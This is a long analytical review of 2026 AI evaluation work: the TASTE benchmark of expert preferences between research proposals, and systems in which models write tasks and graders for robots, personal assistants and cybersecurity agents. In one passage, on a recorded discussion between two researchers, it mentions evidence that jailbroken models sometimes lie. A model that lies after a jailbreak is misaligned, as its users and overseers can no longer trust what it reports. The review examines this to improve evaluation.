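Each label in the benchmark comes from one researcher's scores after discussion. A pair had to pass three filters:

| Filter | What it removes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Pairs where the researcher was not strongly confident about both proposals | Agreement rises from 49% to 68% for proposals on the same question |
| Score gap | Pairs that the researcher scored less than two points apart | Agreement rises from 68% to 83% on the same question, and from 64% to 79% on different questions |
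| Repeated use | Surplus pairs for any proposal that appears more than ten times | The benchmark shrinks from 166 pairs to 92 |

The last filter is necessary because one unusual score can produce dozens of pairs. If a researcher gives a single proposal a 5, it is at least two points above every proposal they scored 3 or lower. Before the cap, one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. The final 92 pairs cover 50 proposals.

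None of the filters checks whether other researchers agree with the label. If Baig and colleagues had kept only the pairs that others confirmed, the agreement rate would have been 100% by construction and therefore uninformative. On 63 pairs, most of the other researchers' comparisons support the label, and on 16, most contradict it. The comparisons are evenly split on six pairs and show no preference on seven.

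The labels also come from very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of them, and three supplied 79.

Often no second researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues had to improvise an estimate of how well an expert would do on the benchmark. For each proposal, they drew a score from researchers who had not discussed it with the one who supplied the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. This gave 77% agreement with the label, excluding ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% figure is approximate, because the estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs they randomly deleted.

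### Scores on 92 comparisons

A model that guesses should score 50%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly. Some models changed their answers considerably when the two proposals swapped places, so every score is an average over both orders.

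For 92 independent guesses, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 points either side of 50%. Fable 5 is at the edge of this range and the other models are inside it. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. Real models share many habits, so their answers aren't independent, but the scores still give little reason to rank one model above another.

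| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (60%) and guessing (50%) | 10 points | 10 points |
| Fable 5 (60%) and Kimi K3 (59%) | 1 point | 14 points |
| Fable 5 (60%) and Claude Opus 5 (51%) | 9 points | 14 points |
| Fable 5 at its highest and lowest settings (60% and 48%) | 12 points | 14 points |
| Researchers (77%) and Fable 5 (60%) | 17 points | 13 points |

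The margins of error for comparing two models, or two settings of one model, assume that their mistakes are unrelated. But both answer the same pairs, so whether a difference could be chance depends on how many pairs one got right and the other got wrong. Fable 5 got about 11 more pairs right at the highest setting. That net gain is unlikely to be chance if no more than 31 answers changed between right and wrong, but it could easily be chance if more did. Fable 5 improved by the same 12 points when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes a real effect more plausible, although that test used the same pairs.

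Only the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is clearly larger than its margin, and that gap depends partly on four proposals that appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. On the other 52 pairs, the researchers' estimated agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a gap of eight points with a margin of about 18 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, drops from 56% to 40%.

The comparison also favours the researchers, because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. When a reader raised this in the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the authors replied that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers agreed on only 59% of widely separated pairs from different questions. Those weren't the benchmark's pairs, but the figure is close enough to Fable 5's score that *TASTE* doesn't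 show that a researcher working alone does better. Another reader thought neither side could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only ten minutes per proposal and the models had no web search.

The newest model with a published TASTE score is Opus 5, from July 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are more recent, and the evidence about their research judgement comes from other tests.

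### What the rubric and the examples conveyed

Baig and colleagues also varied what the models knew about the raters. They could receive the researchers' rubric, examples of earlier ratings with comments, both, or neither:

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

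With margins this wide, the scores show no consistent benefit from examples. The models' written explanations are more informative. One model called a researcher "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and worked out which techniques the researcher tended to like. The models had learned a rater's habits from the examples, but not the reasons for the ratings.

The models also did not always follow the rubric, which told both them and the researchers to disregard how well a proposal answered its question. On pairs written for the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on this 42% of the time, compared with 5% on other pairs. Fable 5 got 31% of the same-question pairs right when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. There are only 18 such pairs, but the fix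 is easy, since the task's author can leave out of the prompt any information the grader is meant to ignore.

Some of the models' other mistakes look like a difference in priorities. When Baig and colleagues asked the models which of two proposals was more novel, the answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models tended to prefer the project they judged more important, and those judgements of importance barely matched the researchers' preferences. The models could often identify the more original idea but gave originality less weight than the researchers did. TASTE counts this as an error, though someone who thinks safety research should put importance first might side with the models.

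### What clear cases leave out

The filters keep a small share of the decisions researchers have to make. Of about 8,500 scored comparisons between proposals for different questions, only 135 (1.6%) had both strong confidence and a two-point gap.

In one recorded discussion, two researchers compared proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One favoured directly checking whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, as a simple first step. The other thought this unoriginal and preferred a different proposal, citing evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They didn't resolve the disagreement, and the first researcher scored both proposals 3. Without a two-point gap, that judgement can't enter the benchmark, even though researchers regularly have to choose between an obvious first step and a more original idea. *Registered report protocol*,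 a plan for a study of grant reviewing, points out that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different expertise.

Clear cases are probably easier as well. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), automatic scores matched human ratings better where the raters agreed with one another, with the correlation for writing style rising from 0.52 to 0.88. TASTE's results are inconclusive on this point. Fable 5 matched 64% of the labels that other researchers supported and 56% of those they opposed, but those researchers opposed only 16 labels, and Kimi K3 did about equally well on both groups.

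Baig and colleagues have a good reason for accepting the loss. For tasks like this, they see no ground truth except human judgement, and where people disagree it is unclear whose judgement to use. They had also seen the effect of unreliable labels in a separate exercise, where researchers compared human-written proposals with machine-written ones without a discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result would have looked much the same if one kind had been far better.

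More raters could recover some of the contested pairs. Suppose each researcher independently matches the majority view of all such experts with probability q. Two researchers agree when both match it or both miss it, with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% then corresponds to q of about 0.62, and a vote among nine researchers would find the majority view about 78% of the time. But 53% is too close to 50% to rule out that q is 0.5, in which case no number of raters would help. And when researchers disagree because they have different priorities, a vote shows only which priority is more popular. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found that most of the factors it studied, such as reviewers' experience and expertise, had little effect on agreement. Choosing raters more carefully may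 therefore not help much either.

### Errors that experts share

Reliable labels can still be wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from UK AISI, distinguishes two kinds of fuzzy task. In the first, people can easily make the judgement even though they couldn't write out the rule, as when deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In the second, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples of the second kind include deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, which is close to what TASTE's raters did.

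Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. A panel of them would have agreed with one another, and discussion would have done little to change their minds. Experiments, and later Einstein's theory, corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety cannot count on such a correction, because the mistake might be discovered only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. They also expect training on human approval to make matters worse, since the errors that survive it are the ones reviewers don't notice. They think structured discussion improves human judgement, but probably not enough.

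Extending the earlier calculation shows why agreement can't reveal a shared error. If two researchers agree 77% of the time, q is about 0.87. Suppose the majority view is wrong on a share s of the pairs. The researchers agree 77% of the time whatever s is. A model that always picked the truly better proposal would match the labels on 0.87(1 − s) + 0.13s of the pairs. If s is 20%, that model would score 72%, below the researchers' 77%. A model that always predicted the majority view would score 87%.

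The raters in TASTE are more likely to share an error because all ten came through two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation, and the proposals they saw had been selected in a way that favoured familiar ideas. But the objection doesn't show that the raters were wrong about these 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues claim only to measure how well models predict researchers' preferences. They point out that a model that predicted these preferences well could stand in for a researcher's feedback in everyday work. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using experts' verdicts as the ground truth when testing methods of supervision on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't.

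Another option is to have experts rate something narrower. In LMCA, a collection of 1,461 arguments about topics such as philosophy and AI risk, raters judge how good an argument against a position is, which they can do without knowing whether the position is true. For a validation set of about 50 arguments, four to six people rated each argument separately and then discussed the ratings for seven to eight hours in total. Even so, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that an ideal model would score only about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings are noisy. LMCA also comes closer than TASTE to having a grader that works on new material. Given the rubric and three rated arguments against a position, a model rates a fourth, newly written argument fairly accurately, though any error the raters share would carry over.

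### What the results of the research could add

The obvious check is to carry out the proposals, which can change the verdict. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

Doing this for all 50 TASTE proposals could cost up to $3 million in computing alone, because each project in the Fellows Program lasts four months and has a computing budget of $15,000 a month. Some of the 93 seed proposals have presumably become real projects, and collecting their results would be much cheaper. But researchers rarely carry out the proposals they reject, so these results couldn't show whether the rejected proposals would have done better.

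Kanke avoided that bias by using small experiments and running all of them. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each proposed experiments based on recent papers, predicted the results and ranked the experiments. Other AI agents then attempted all 415. The experiment a model ranked highest was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would be, but not measurably more often than the experiment the model had written down first.

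Even here, with the outcomes known, three AI models still had to judge which experiments had been most valuable. The success criteria were also partly arbitrary. Four sets of proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewing models rated all four results as supporting it. Three of the experiments met their own criterion of a 5 percentage point difference, but the fourth failed because it required 8.

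Newer models do well on tasks with a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight machine-learning problems and had a separate AI agent do the programming, so that the result depended on the choice of experiments. To reach a comparable result, the best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with the low scores on TASTE, which requires a judgement before any results exist. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and a model could look at each result before choosing its next experiment.

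The papers that researchers go on to publish are another kind of later evidence. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals often matched the papers' tasks and methods but rarely their concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But the published papers and the reviewers both reflect what the field already believes, so this comparison would also reward proposals that repeat the field's errors.

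Project results could settle only some of the disagreements among TASTE's raters. If two researchers expect a technique to generalise differently, an experiment can show who was right, and differences of this kind caused 23% of the recorded disagreements. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, so they could still disagree about which project was the better choice after seeing the same results.

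## ScaleEvals, Claw-Anything and EvoProbe: example tasks given to a model that writes new ones

TASTE can't grade a new pair of proposals until experts have rated it. Three systems from 2026 don't need experts to rate each new task, because a model writes the task together with its grader. People use few-shot examples to show the model what they want, and add written rules for what the examples don't specify.

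The three systems test robots, personal assistants and cybersecurity agents. All three have examples that people chose and tasks that models wrote, but none has a complete set of named axes with permitted values. Their tasks are also less fuzzy than TASTE's. For example, anyone can see whether a banana is on a plate, though it is hard to write a program that can tell from a video.

### A library of robot tasks

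*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) tests policies, the models that control robots. Normally a person has to put the objects back after every attempt and score it by hand. In ScaleEvals, the objects stay where the last attempt left them. A model called AutoPrompter writes a task for the objects in a camera image, the robot attempts it, and a second model, AutoGrader, scores the video. This cuts the human work for 100 attempts from four hours to five minutes.

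AutoPrompter works from a library of example tasks, each with an instruction, the objects it needs, a difficulty and a rubric. Sandhu and colleagues print seven representative instructions:

| Instruction | Skill | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Put the banana on the green plate | Transfer (moving an object to a new place) | Easy |
| Center the cup on the plate | Spatial reasoning | Medium |
| Stack the red cube on the yellow cube | Precision | Medium |
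| Turn the apple so its stem points up | Reposing (changing an object's orientation) | Hard |
| Push the yellow cube into the black square | Contact-rich manipulation | Easy |
| Open the drawer fully | Articulation (moving a hinged or sliding part) | Easy |
| Open the drawer, put the marker in, close it, then stack the cubes | Several | Expert |

According to Sandhu and colleagues, the examples calibrate difficulty, show how to divide a task into steps that AutoGrader can check, and discourage AutoPrompter from writing mostly simple pick-and-place tasks. A suite of pick-and-place tasks could rank policies misleadingly. From earlier results, the researchers predicted that the policy π0.5 would beat GR00T N1.7 at placing objects but lose to it at rotating them. They tried ten new instructions, five of each kind, with eight attempts per policy. The predicted order of three policies was right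 for nine of the ten. The five rotation instructions all ask for the same quarter-turn, so this is closer to two successful predictions than to nine. It still shows that the mix of skills tested can decide which policy looks better.

AutoPrompter's 2,486 accepted tasks were varied, with 26 verbs and 32 objects, and only 28% of them carried the transfer label. The example library may not be the only reason for this variety. The prompt also contains a long list of verbs and an explicit rule against writing only pick-and-place tasks. The objects on the table also affect which tasks get written, since a drawer is likely to lead to tasks about opening it. Sandhu and colleagues don't report running AutoPrompter without its examples.

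### From the apple to a new task

AutoPrompter has to give every task a rubric of two to four milestones. Each milestone is a yes/no question with a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the questions run from easiest to hardest. For "Place the marker in a cup", the three questions are whether the robot grasped the marker, whether it picked the marker up, and whether the marker ended up in the cup.

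For the apple, a rubric under these rules could give 0.2 for grasping it, 0.3 for turning it and 0.5 for leaving the stem pointing up. Now suppose the camera shows a pink mug lying on its side. With the apple as a guide, AutoPrompter might write "Turn the pink mug upright", rate it 6.5 out of 10, and produce this rubric:

| Question for AutoGrader | Weight |
|---|---|
| Did the robot grasp the pink mug? | 0.2 |
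| Did the robot raise the rim of the pink mug off the table? | 0.3 |
| Did the robot leave the pink mug standing upright? | 0.5 |

The apple example shows that an object's orientation can be the whole goal, even if the object stays in place, and that a robot can earn credit for partial progress.

AutoGrader answers each question separately, without seeing the instruction or the other questions, so it couldn't tell what "it" refers to in "Is it upright?" "Is the pink mug upright?" names the object, but if an earlier attempt left the mug standing, a robot that did nothing would earn half the marks. One of the sample questions in AutoPrompter's prompt has this same weakness, because it asks only whether the drawer ended up mostly open.

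The library and the written rules are also inconsistent about difficulty. Opening the drawer is an easy example in the library, but the prompt's description of the difficulty levels lists articulation under "hard". This affects the test because the robot gets 30 seconds for an easy task and 90 for a hard one. The apple task is a hard example, but the prompt's description of "hard" doesn't mention orientation, so AutoPrompter can learn only from the example that orientation can make a task hard.

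Difficulty also affects the ranking. Different policies receive different tasks, so Sandhu and colleagues pair up attempts at similar tasks of similar estimated difficulty. If the two policies complete P₁ and P₂ per cent of their tasks, the first receives a share of the win equal to

(P₁ + 0.01) / (P₁ + P₂ + 0.02).

A policy that makes 60% progress against another policy's 20% gets about 0.75 of the win, and so does one that makes 6% against 2%. If both score zero, each gets half. But if AutoGrader then wrongly credits one of them with a milestone worth 20%, that policy gets almost the whole win.

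### How well the robot grader agrees with people

People checked 1,454 of AutoGrader's answers, taken from 525 attempts, and agreed with 90.7% of them. A grader that always answered "no" would have matched people about 82% of the time, because the robots failed most milestones. AutoGrader answered "yes" for 94.5% of the milestones that a robot achieved, but only 66.7% of its "yes" answers were correct. The 82% follows from these figures. If robots achieved a share *a* of the milestones, AutoGrader missed 0.055*a* and wrongly awarded about 0.47*a*. These errors add up to the 9.3% of answers that were wrong, so *a* is about 18%, and the robots failed the other 82%.

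Sandhu and colleagues found that the errors were concentrated in articulation and rotation tasks, where it can be hard to see an object's final position, so the apple and drawer tasks are among those AutoGrader is most likely to get wrong. Correcting its answers lowered all five policies' scores but didn't change their ranking.

The ranking also matched the one from a separate manual test of 20 tasks, except that the bottom two policies were swapped. A random order would agree at least this well 5 times in 120, or about 4% of the time. The manual test also showed that the written rules exclude a task the robot can do. AutoPrompter is not allowed to write folding tasks, because its prompt lists folding among the things the robot physically cannot do, but GR00T N1.7 got full marks in both of its attempts to fold a towel.

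In ScaleEvals, no human checks the tasks themselves. If a task fails automatic checks for safety and for whether its objects are visible, AutoPrompter writes another. Sandhu and colleagues don't report how often tasks fail these checks.

### A seed task adapted to an invented user

*Claw-Anything* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that can use a person's email, calendar, notes and phone. A model simulates the user's life and writes the tasks. It starts from seed tasks, which are less complete than canonical tasks because they are abstract patterns with no materials or grader.

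In one seed, "Hidden information conflict", the official sources indicate that everything is fine, but an informal one, such as a group chat, reveals a problem. The seed lists five steps a good assistant would take and four elements the generator may adapt: the request, the hidden source, a way to check it, and the options for what to do.

The generator adapts this pattern to an invented user, such as Abdullah Rashid, a senior engineer on large Saudi construction projects who won't sign off on an answer to a site query until he has checked it in person. For him, the seed might become a request to confirm Thursday's concrete delivery. The calendar shows the delivery as on schedule, but the supplier sent a message that morning saying the mixing plant has broken down. A good assistant would find the message and look for confirmation instead of simply telling him the delivery is on schedule.

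This comes closer to named axes than the ScaleEvals library does, because the seed specifies which elements may change and which steps must stay. However, it doesn't list permitted values. The choice of user is also a more substantive axis than it seems, because it changes which sources should be trusted. According to the seed, a delivery rider should trust traffic news from other riders over the platform's navigation, while an executive should trust a secretary's confirmation over informal news.

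Before writing a task, the generator simulates months of activity by repeatedly adding events based on seed tasks, along with irrelevant ones such as drafting an email and discarding it. It then takes a snapshot of the simulated world and writes the request, a reference solution and a grader.

### Graders written with privileged information

The assistant in *Claw-Anything* has to search an average of about 190,000 words of records. The model that writes the grader doesn't have to solve the task, because it is given the relevant facts, including that the plant has broken down and where the message is.

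The grader can also check what the assistant did in the simulated services, not just what it claims to have done. *OpenComputer* (2026) shows that such access can help. On 120 computer tasks, programs that read the applications' exact state agreed with human verdicts 113 times, while a model that judged from the agent's actions and screenshots agreed 95 times.

Privileged information makes it easier to check whether an assistant met a goal, but it doesn't clarify an unclear goal. Two graders could both know about the broken plant and still disagree about whether the assistant should cancel the delivery or ask Rashid first.

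The grader's author also has incomplete information. Lin and colleagues describe it as having a "god's-eye view", but it receives only the information created for the task, without the background events added as noise. Suppose one of those events is a later message saying that the plant is running again. If the assistant found the message and correctly confirmed the delivery, the grader would mark this as wrong. Lin and colleagues intend the background events not to interfere with the task, but a model also invents these events and could introduce such a conflict.

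The grader also cannot correct a misunderstanding that it shares with the reference solution. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an extreme case in software testing, in which the reference program also produces the reference answers. The two always agree, so an error in meaning can go undetected indefinitely.

A grader may also reject good solutions that its author didn't think of. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write grading programs for 222 agent tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also found that model-written graders mostly err by rejecting correct work. The models in both experiments had no reference solution, so the graders in *Claw-Anything* should do better. But an author who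 knew the right outcome could still have made some of these mistakes. One program in *VerifierBench* rejected all nine valid solutions to a credit-card task because they included a harmless look-up that wasn't on the program's list of permitted actions.

Lin and colleagues take two precautions against this. First, the assistant passes if the outcome is correct, whatever steps it took. Second, before people review a benchmark task, a strong agent carries out the reference solution to test whether the grader accepts the result. This test would catch graders that reject everything, which caused 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. It would still miss a grader that accepts only the reference solution.

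People reviewed all 200 tasks in the benchmark, while another 2,000 training tasks went through only automatic checks. Lin and colleagues don't report how many tasks they rejected or how often the graders agreed with people.

They have good evidence that the tasks depend on the records. On tasks that need the user's activity history, hiding it lowered the pass rate from 21% to zero, so an assistant evidently can't pass these by guessing. Their other experiments are harder to interpret. Pass rates fell as they added background events, rounds of simulation and conflicts between sources, and they take some of these results as signs of realism. But each added event could also conflict with a grader written without it, so faulty grading could explain some of the fall.

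Training on 1,500 successful attempts raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, from 9.8% to 33.5%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.7's 31.8%. Lin and colleagues used different invented users for training and testing, but they don't say that the seed tasks differed too. So the model may have improved partly by learning habits that fit recurring patterns in the tasks, such as always looking for a message that contradicts the calendar.

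### The same 17 examples for eight generators

It is hard to tell from ScaleEvals and *Claw-Anything* how much the choice of generator matters. In *EvoProbe*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave eight generator models the same instructions and the same 17 examples from Cybench, an existing set of cybersecurity exercises. The examples are complete tasks with solutions, two or three in each of six categories. Each model had to study the examples in a category, work out what made them difficult, and write a new task with its own scoring program.

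Guo and colleagues kept one task per category from each generator, 48 in all, and had all eight models attempt every task three times. The scores run from 0 to 10:

| Generator | Average score of the other seven models on its tasks | Its own average score on all 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 3.23 | 7.74 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.97 | 6.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.20 | 7.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.37 | 4.81 |
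| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 6.88 | 4.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.06 | 4.23 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 7.15 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 7.33 | 6.36 |

The other models scored more than twice as high on tasks written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 as on those written by GPT-5.6-Terra. Solving skill doesn't fully explain this, because the DeepSeek model was the third-best solver but wrote the easiest tasks. Each generator contributed only six tasks, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between groups is large, with scores averaging 3.8 on the 18 tasks from the three OpenAI models and 7.0 on the other 30. Filtering may have narrowed this gap, since Guo and colleagues discarded every task on which an earlier DeepSeek model got full marks.

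A low score can also mean that a task is broken, so these results depend on the checks between task and grader. Guo and colleagues first start the task's software and run a reference solution through the scoring program. They then check several other things:

- whether the instructions, the reference and the scoring program agree on the number of subtasks, their answers and their points;
- whether a sample answer or an accessible file gives away the solution;
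- whether a failed trial run was the solver's fault or the task's, for example because a necessary clue was out of reach.

AI agents do much of this, and people make the final decision. The last check is needed because a reference solution can pass even if a solver couldn't find the answers from what the task provides, since its author already knows them.

The generators wrote 169 candidate tasks over two rounds, and Guo and colleagues kept 66. They kept only one task per category from each generator in each round, however many were valid, so these counts don't show how many candidates were invalid.

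In the second round, the three generators that had written the hardest tasks also received a summary of where solvers had succeeded and failed. The average score fell from 4.07 on their first 18 tasks to 3.59 on their next 18, and all eight models scored lower. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so their lower scores aren't independent evidence that the summary helped. If average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across tasks, the difference between two sets of 18 has a standard error of 1 point, about twice the fall that Guo and colleagues observed. The summary may have made the tasks harder, but a few unusually hard tasks in the second set could also have lowered the average.

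### What came from examples and what needed a rule

None of the three projects compared its generator with and without examples. The evidence about what the examples contributed therefore comes from the prompts and from the tasks that the generators wrote:

| Feature | How people conveyed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill or puzzle | Mostly examples or seeds, plus a list of verbs in ScaleEvals | The robot tasks covered all seven skills, and many assistant tasks did depend on the user's history |
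| Difficulty | Examples, with written levels in ScaleEvals and feedback in EvoProbe's second round | Levels and examples conflicted in ScaleEvals, and EvoProbe's generators differed widely |
| Form of the rubric | Examples and detailed rules in ScaleEvals and EvoProbe | The graders could use it, but the wording could still allow undeserved credit |
| What the system can do or use | Rules | The generators could not have inferred the limits from examples |

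Examples seem to be best at conveying the kind of task wanted. It would be hard to write a definition of reposing that covers every way an object might need turning, but the apple example makes the idea clear at once. Examples can also pass on unintended features, as with Bloom's politically charged questions.

Limits have to be stated as rules because examples show only what is allowed. None of the seven robot examples involves pouring, but AutoPrompter can't tell from this whether the robot is unable to pour or the library just happens not to include it. It also can't tell from an image whether an object exceeds the robot's half-kilogram weight limit, so Sandhu and colleagues state both limits in the prompt. Similarly, Lin and colleagues list the services that a task may use, and Guo and colleagues require four to six subtasks worth exactly ten points in total.

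Some rules seem to have been added to fix mistakes that the examples didn't prevent. AutoPrompter's prompt warns twice against rating difficulty from 0 to 1, although the examples include difficulty ratings. The rubric weights do run from 0 to 1, which may have caused the mistake. Another note allows "watermelon slice" as an object name even though slicing is forbidden.

A direct test of the examples would take little work, at least for ScaleEvals, because AutoPrompter can write tasks without anyone running a robot. Sandhu and colleagues could give it the same few hundred camera images with and without the library, keep every rule in place, and count the pick-and-place tasks in each set.

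## General-Agent and AutoDataBench: checking that generated tasks are solvable and new

Even when a reference solution passes a model-written task's grader, a solver may be unable to find the answer, and the task may differ only superficially from the example it was based on. Two systems from 2026 check for these problems automatically. General-Agent has a second model attempt each new task many times and uses the pass rate to decide whether to keep the task. AutoDataBench also rejects tasks that merely disguise the original. Both systems deal with tasks for training models, which affects how hard the tasks should be, but evaluation tasks need the same checks.

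### A spa booking in five tiers

Prime Intellect, a company that makes tools for training models, describes General-Agent in *General Agent* (2026). A model called the synthesizer picks a setting, such as a day spa, and builds a small database with tools for searching and changing the records. It then writes a customer's request, a solution, and a program that checks the database afterwards.

The day spa's first request comes from Sarah, who wants a Swedish massage with any available therapist. The solution lists the services and the therapists, then books an appointment. The checking program looks for a booked appointment in Sarah's name for the right service. It must reject the original database and accept the database after the solution has run.

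The synthesizer then extends this seed through four harder tiers, using nine strategies:

- several steps whose results the solver has to combine;
- conditional rules, such as a special facial for customers with sensitive skin;
- links between records, such as using no therapist twice;
- stricter limits on price or rating;
- a larger database;
- new kinds of record, such as packages and products;
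- extra tools that look useful but have no part in the solution;
- typing errors in the request;
- ambiguity, such as a service whose record contradicts its name.

Every family must use at least five of these. They resemble named axes, mostly substantive ones, but have no lists of permitted values. No person has vouched for a canonical task or grader either, because the synthesizer also writes the seed.

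At each tier, GPT-5-mini attempts the task 20 times. If its pass rate falls outside the tier's band, the synthesizer revises the task and tries again. Prime Intellect later measured the spa family with 50 attempts per model:

| Tier | Target band | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Tools | Steps in the solution | Database records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–100% | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 60–80% | 75% | 100% | 7 | 6 | 26 |
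| 2 | 40–60% | 55% | 66% | 7 | 8 | 97 |
| 3 | 20–40% | 35% | 10% | 12 | 8 | 122 |
| 4 | 0–20% | 20% | 22% | 12 | 8 | 184 |

GLM-5.1, the model that wrote the tasks, did worse on tier 3 than on tier 4, so the order of difficulty depends partly on the solver.

In tier 4, the customer is Mia, who is pregnant and wants a facial for sensitive skin, a soft massage and a simple nail treatment for at most $210. GLM-5.1 usually books the "Prenatal Massage", which is listed as medium pressure, but the right answer is the "Couples Massage", which is listed as light. Prime Intellect sees this as a failure to check the data, and Mia did ask for a soft massage. But a receptionist might reasonably think that a massage designed for pregnant customers suits her better than one designed for two people. The program can check the pressure exactly, but someone first had to decide that pressure matters more than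 the massage's intended purpose. Part of the low pass rate may come from this unclear goal.

Tier 2 may also contain an error. The printed request gives the customer, Olivia, a budget of $200, but Prime Intellect describes the limit as $195. This could be a slip in the description, but if the program enforces $195, it would reject a good set of bookings that costs $198.

More than 1,000 copies of GLM-5.1 ran in parallel for several days and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 settings. Five tiers in every setting would have made 5,200, so about 700 are missing. GPT-5-mini's average pass rate on tier 4 was 25.1%, so some accepted tasks must have been above the tier's 20% limit. GLM-5.1 averaged 79.2% on the same tier, with a median of 98%, so most of the hardest tasks were easy for it.

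Prime Intellect trained models on the corpus in two ways. In the first, a small Qwen model attempted the tasks and learned from its successes. Its average score rose from 30% to about 70%, but this was measured on the tasks it trained on. In the second, the base version of Nemotron-3-Nano learned to imitate about 4,400 of GLM-5.1's attempts, including failed ones. Its score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on part of MCP-Atlas, a test of longer jobs with real tools. The fully trained version of the same model scores 73.5% and 45.5%. The improvement carried over to tools outside the corpus, but a base model that starts near zero might gain as much from any collection of tool-use transcripts. Prime Intellect doesn't report a comparison with training on other transcripts.

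### What a pass rate can and cannot show

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a task by comparing attempts that succeed with attempts that fail, so it learns nothing if they all end the same way. In a 2026 post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain reported what 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell training tasks look for in a task. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might discard a task once a model solves it about 70% of the time.

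The two forms of the minimum are not quite equivalent. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The rule would therefore drop about 27% of such tasks, compared with about 8% if the model had 128 attempts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek and the source of General-Agent's simple-to-hard method, kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

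A task that a model never solves may be hard or broken. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new tasks are impossible and a model solves each of the others 2% of the time. After 64 attempts at each task, the model will have failed every attempt on the 100 impossible tasks and on about 247 of the others. Keeping all 347 gives a set in which 29% of the tasks are broken, and dropping them all loses 247 solvable tasks. One of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain would keep a task the model never solved only if another person had solved it without seeing the solution.

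General-Agent's hardest tier can't filter out broken tasks in this way, because its band extends down to zero. The synthesizer's instructions, which SkillsMP's *synthesize-task* reproduces, warn about one fault that got through. Some requests gave a date without a year, so the solver used an earlier year than the checking program required. In one tier of one family, this fault caused about 30% of the cases where GLM-5.1 failed every attempt. The instructions now require an explicit year, but their example of a good seed, "Book a hotel in Hangzhou for October 1st," doesn't include one.

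A companion guide, SkillsMP's *cleanup-tasks*, lists cruder faults, such as solutions that refer to missing records or change nothing. In one embassy task, the program required four applications although the request and the solution covered only three applicants. If the solution costs more than the budget allows, the guide recommends raising the budget in the database. The solution then passes, but the grader won't match the request unless someone updates the request too.

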